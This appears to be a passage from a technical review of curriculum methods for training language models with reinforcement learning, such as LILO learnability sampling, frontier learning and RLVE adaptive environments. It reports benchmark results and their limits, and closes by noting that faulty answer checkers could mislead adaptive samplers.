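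DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, then draws more problems (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to an agent that searches for information. But the discarded attempts still take time to generate. At a success rate of p = 0.95, the model needs about three groups of eight attempts to get one with mixed results. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore predicts each problem's difficulty before the model attempts it.

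Filtering also doesn't help a model learn from problems it never solves. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts for only about 35% of a set of hard problems. The paper's method makes such problems easier by giving the model the beginning of a known solution, and a longer beginning makes them easier still. Starting a maze agent in simple levels has a similar purpose.

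### Choosing questions by learnability

LILO works much like SFL, but it chooses questions from an existing set and does so at every training step. It usually draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times and keeps the quarter with the highest learnability.

Foster and colleagues tested LILO with three learning algorithms on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The speed-up in the table compares how many steps each method needed to reach the ordinary method's best test accuracy.

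| Algorithm and training questions | Speed-up in steps | Final accuracy without LILO | Final accuracy with LILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition maths (MATH) | 2.5 times | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO, school maths (GSM8K) | 1.9 times | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO, competition maths (MATH) | 3.2 times | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO, school maths (GSM8K) | 3.3 times | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, mixed maths (ORZ57K) | 1.5 times | 35.5% | 37.1% |

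The saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps, because the model has to attempt questions that the program then rejects. With PPO, each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps roughly halves the training time. With VinePPO, which already makes many attempts per question, the extra time was only 2.5%.

LILO also raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The PPO runs on school maths had levelled off by then, so faster training alone does not explain their gain. Models trained with PPO and VinePPO also improved on two other collections, one of college maths and one of Olympiad questions. With GRPO, accuracy rose on four of five test sets. These questions come from new sources, but nearly all are still maths.

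LILO did not reduce overfitting. On school maths, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO left the ratio between the two unchanged. Foster and colleagues found that refreshing a list of learnable questions only occasionally, as SFL does with mazes, caused severe overfitting in language models. In another test, LILO barely improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, even though many of the questions still had high learnability.

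Their theory is consistent with this limited success. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected improvement from one small update is at most proportional to p(1 − p). Low learnability therefore rules out a large improvement, but high learnability does not ensure one. Their example is a question about how a coin has just landed, which, like the T-mazes, gets a high learnability score even though an agent can learn nothing from it.

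### Generating problems as the model improves

Choosing from a fixed set works only while the set contains suitable problems. Frontier learning, the method of Faro and colleagues, instead changes the settings of a problem generator during training. Like ACCEL, it edits promising levels, and it sometimes tries entirely new ones as well. It scores a problem by

(1 if any attempt succeeded, otherwise 0) − (share of attempts that succeeded)

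The score is zero for problems that the model always or never solves. With eight attempts, its expected value is highest at a success rate of about 26%, so it favours somewhat harder problems than learnability does.

The researchers trained a separate model for each task and tested it on levels excluded from training. The table gives average accuracy over four runs.

| Task | Domain randomisation | PLR on a fixed set of levels | Frontier learning |
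|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 37.6% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 31.0% | 27.5% | 34.7% |
| Dice probabilities | 23.4% | 31.2% | 71.8% |
| Largest island in a grid | 45.2% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

The last two tasks had 500 training steps and the others had 200. On dice probabilities, the other methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps while frontier learning kept improving, so it achieved better final performance, not just faster training. Its lead in decimal arithmetic is much less certain because it is about as large as the variation between runs.

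Editing levels accounted for most of the gain on the dice task. Adding random new levels to PLR raised accuracy to only 33.5%, while adding edits raised it to 62.5%. DAPO's filter reached 25.4% with the same total number of attempts. The comparison puts PLR at a disadvantage, since the original method also draws new levels throughout training.

None of these tests measures transfer between tasks. For example, a model trained on dice problems was tested on dice problems with new numbers of dice and faces, not on Sokoban.

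### Do the gains extend to unseen kinds of task?

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They wrote 400 environments, each a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku or finding integrals, and checks the answers. Each environment starts at its easiest setting. Once the model succeeds in at least 90% of attempts at the hardest current setting, the program adds a harder one and eventually drops the easiest. Automatic domain randomisation widens a robot's parameter ranges in a similar way.

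The researchers first compared adaptive and fixed difficulty in sorting and multiplication. When the fixed range was too easy, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was very wide, few problems were suitably difficult. Adaptive difficulty kept the share of problems with mixed results highest and also gave better accuracy on 50 environments the model had never trained on. It then beat a wide fixed range when four different models trained on 256 environments at once.

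Training on a wider variety of tasks also helped. Zeng and colleagues trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with each increase. Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from more kinds of problem rather than more problems. However, the same team wrote the training and test environments, so the two sets may share a style that makes transfer easier.

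Results on six outside benchmarks in maths, programming and logic partly address that concern. The starting model's performance had levelled off. Training it on all 400 environments raised average accuracy by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of processor time, while continuing with the original training data added only 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. This shows that practice on generated puzzles can improve results on tasks the puzzles were not designed to resemble. The comparison cannot show how much adaptation contributed, because both the problems and the way their difficulty adapts were changed.

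Puzzles are easier to generate and check than most work that agents do with software. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), some systems now write the code for new environments, while ZeroGUI generates tasks from a program's current screen and judges success from screenshots. Zeng and colleagues tried to write their environments with language models but had trouble getting clear instructions, valid problems and reliable checks, so they wrote all 400 by hand. Adaptive sampling could make a faulty check more harmful. If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, the model's attempts will get mixed marks, and the sampler may keep selecting that problem because it appears to be the right difficulty.
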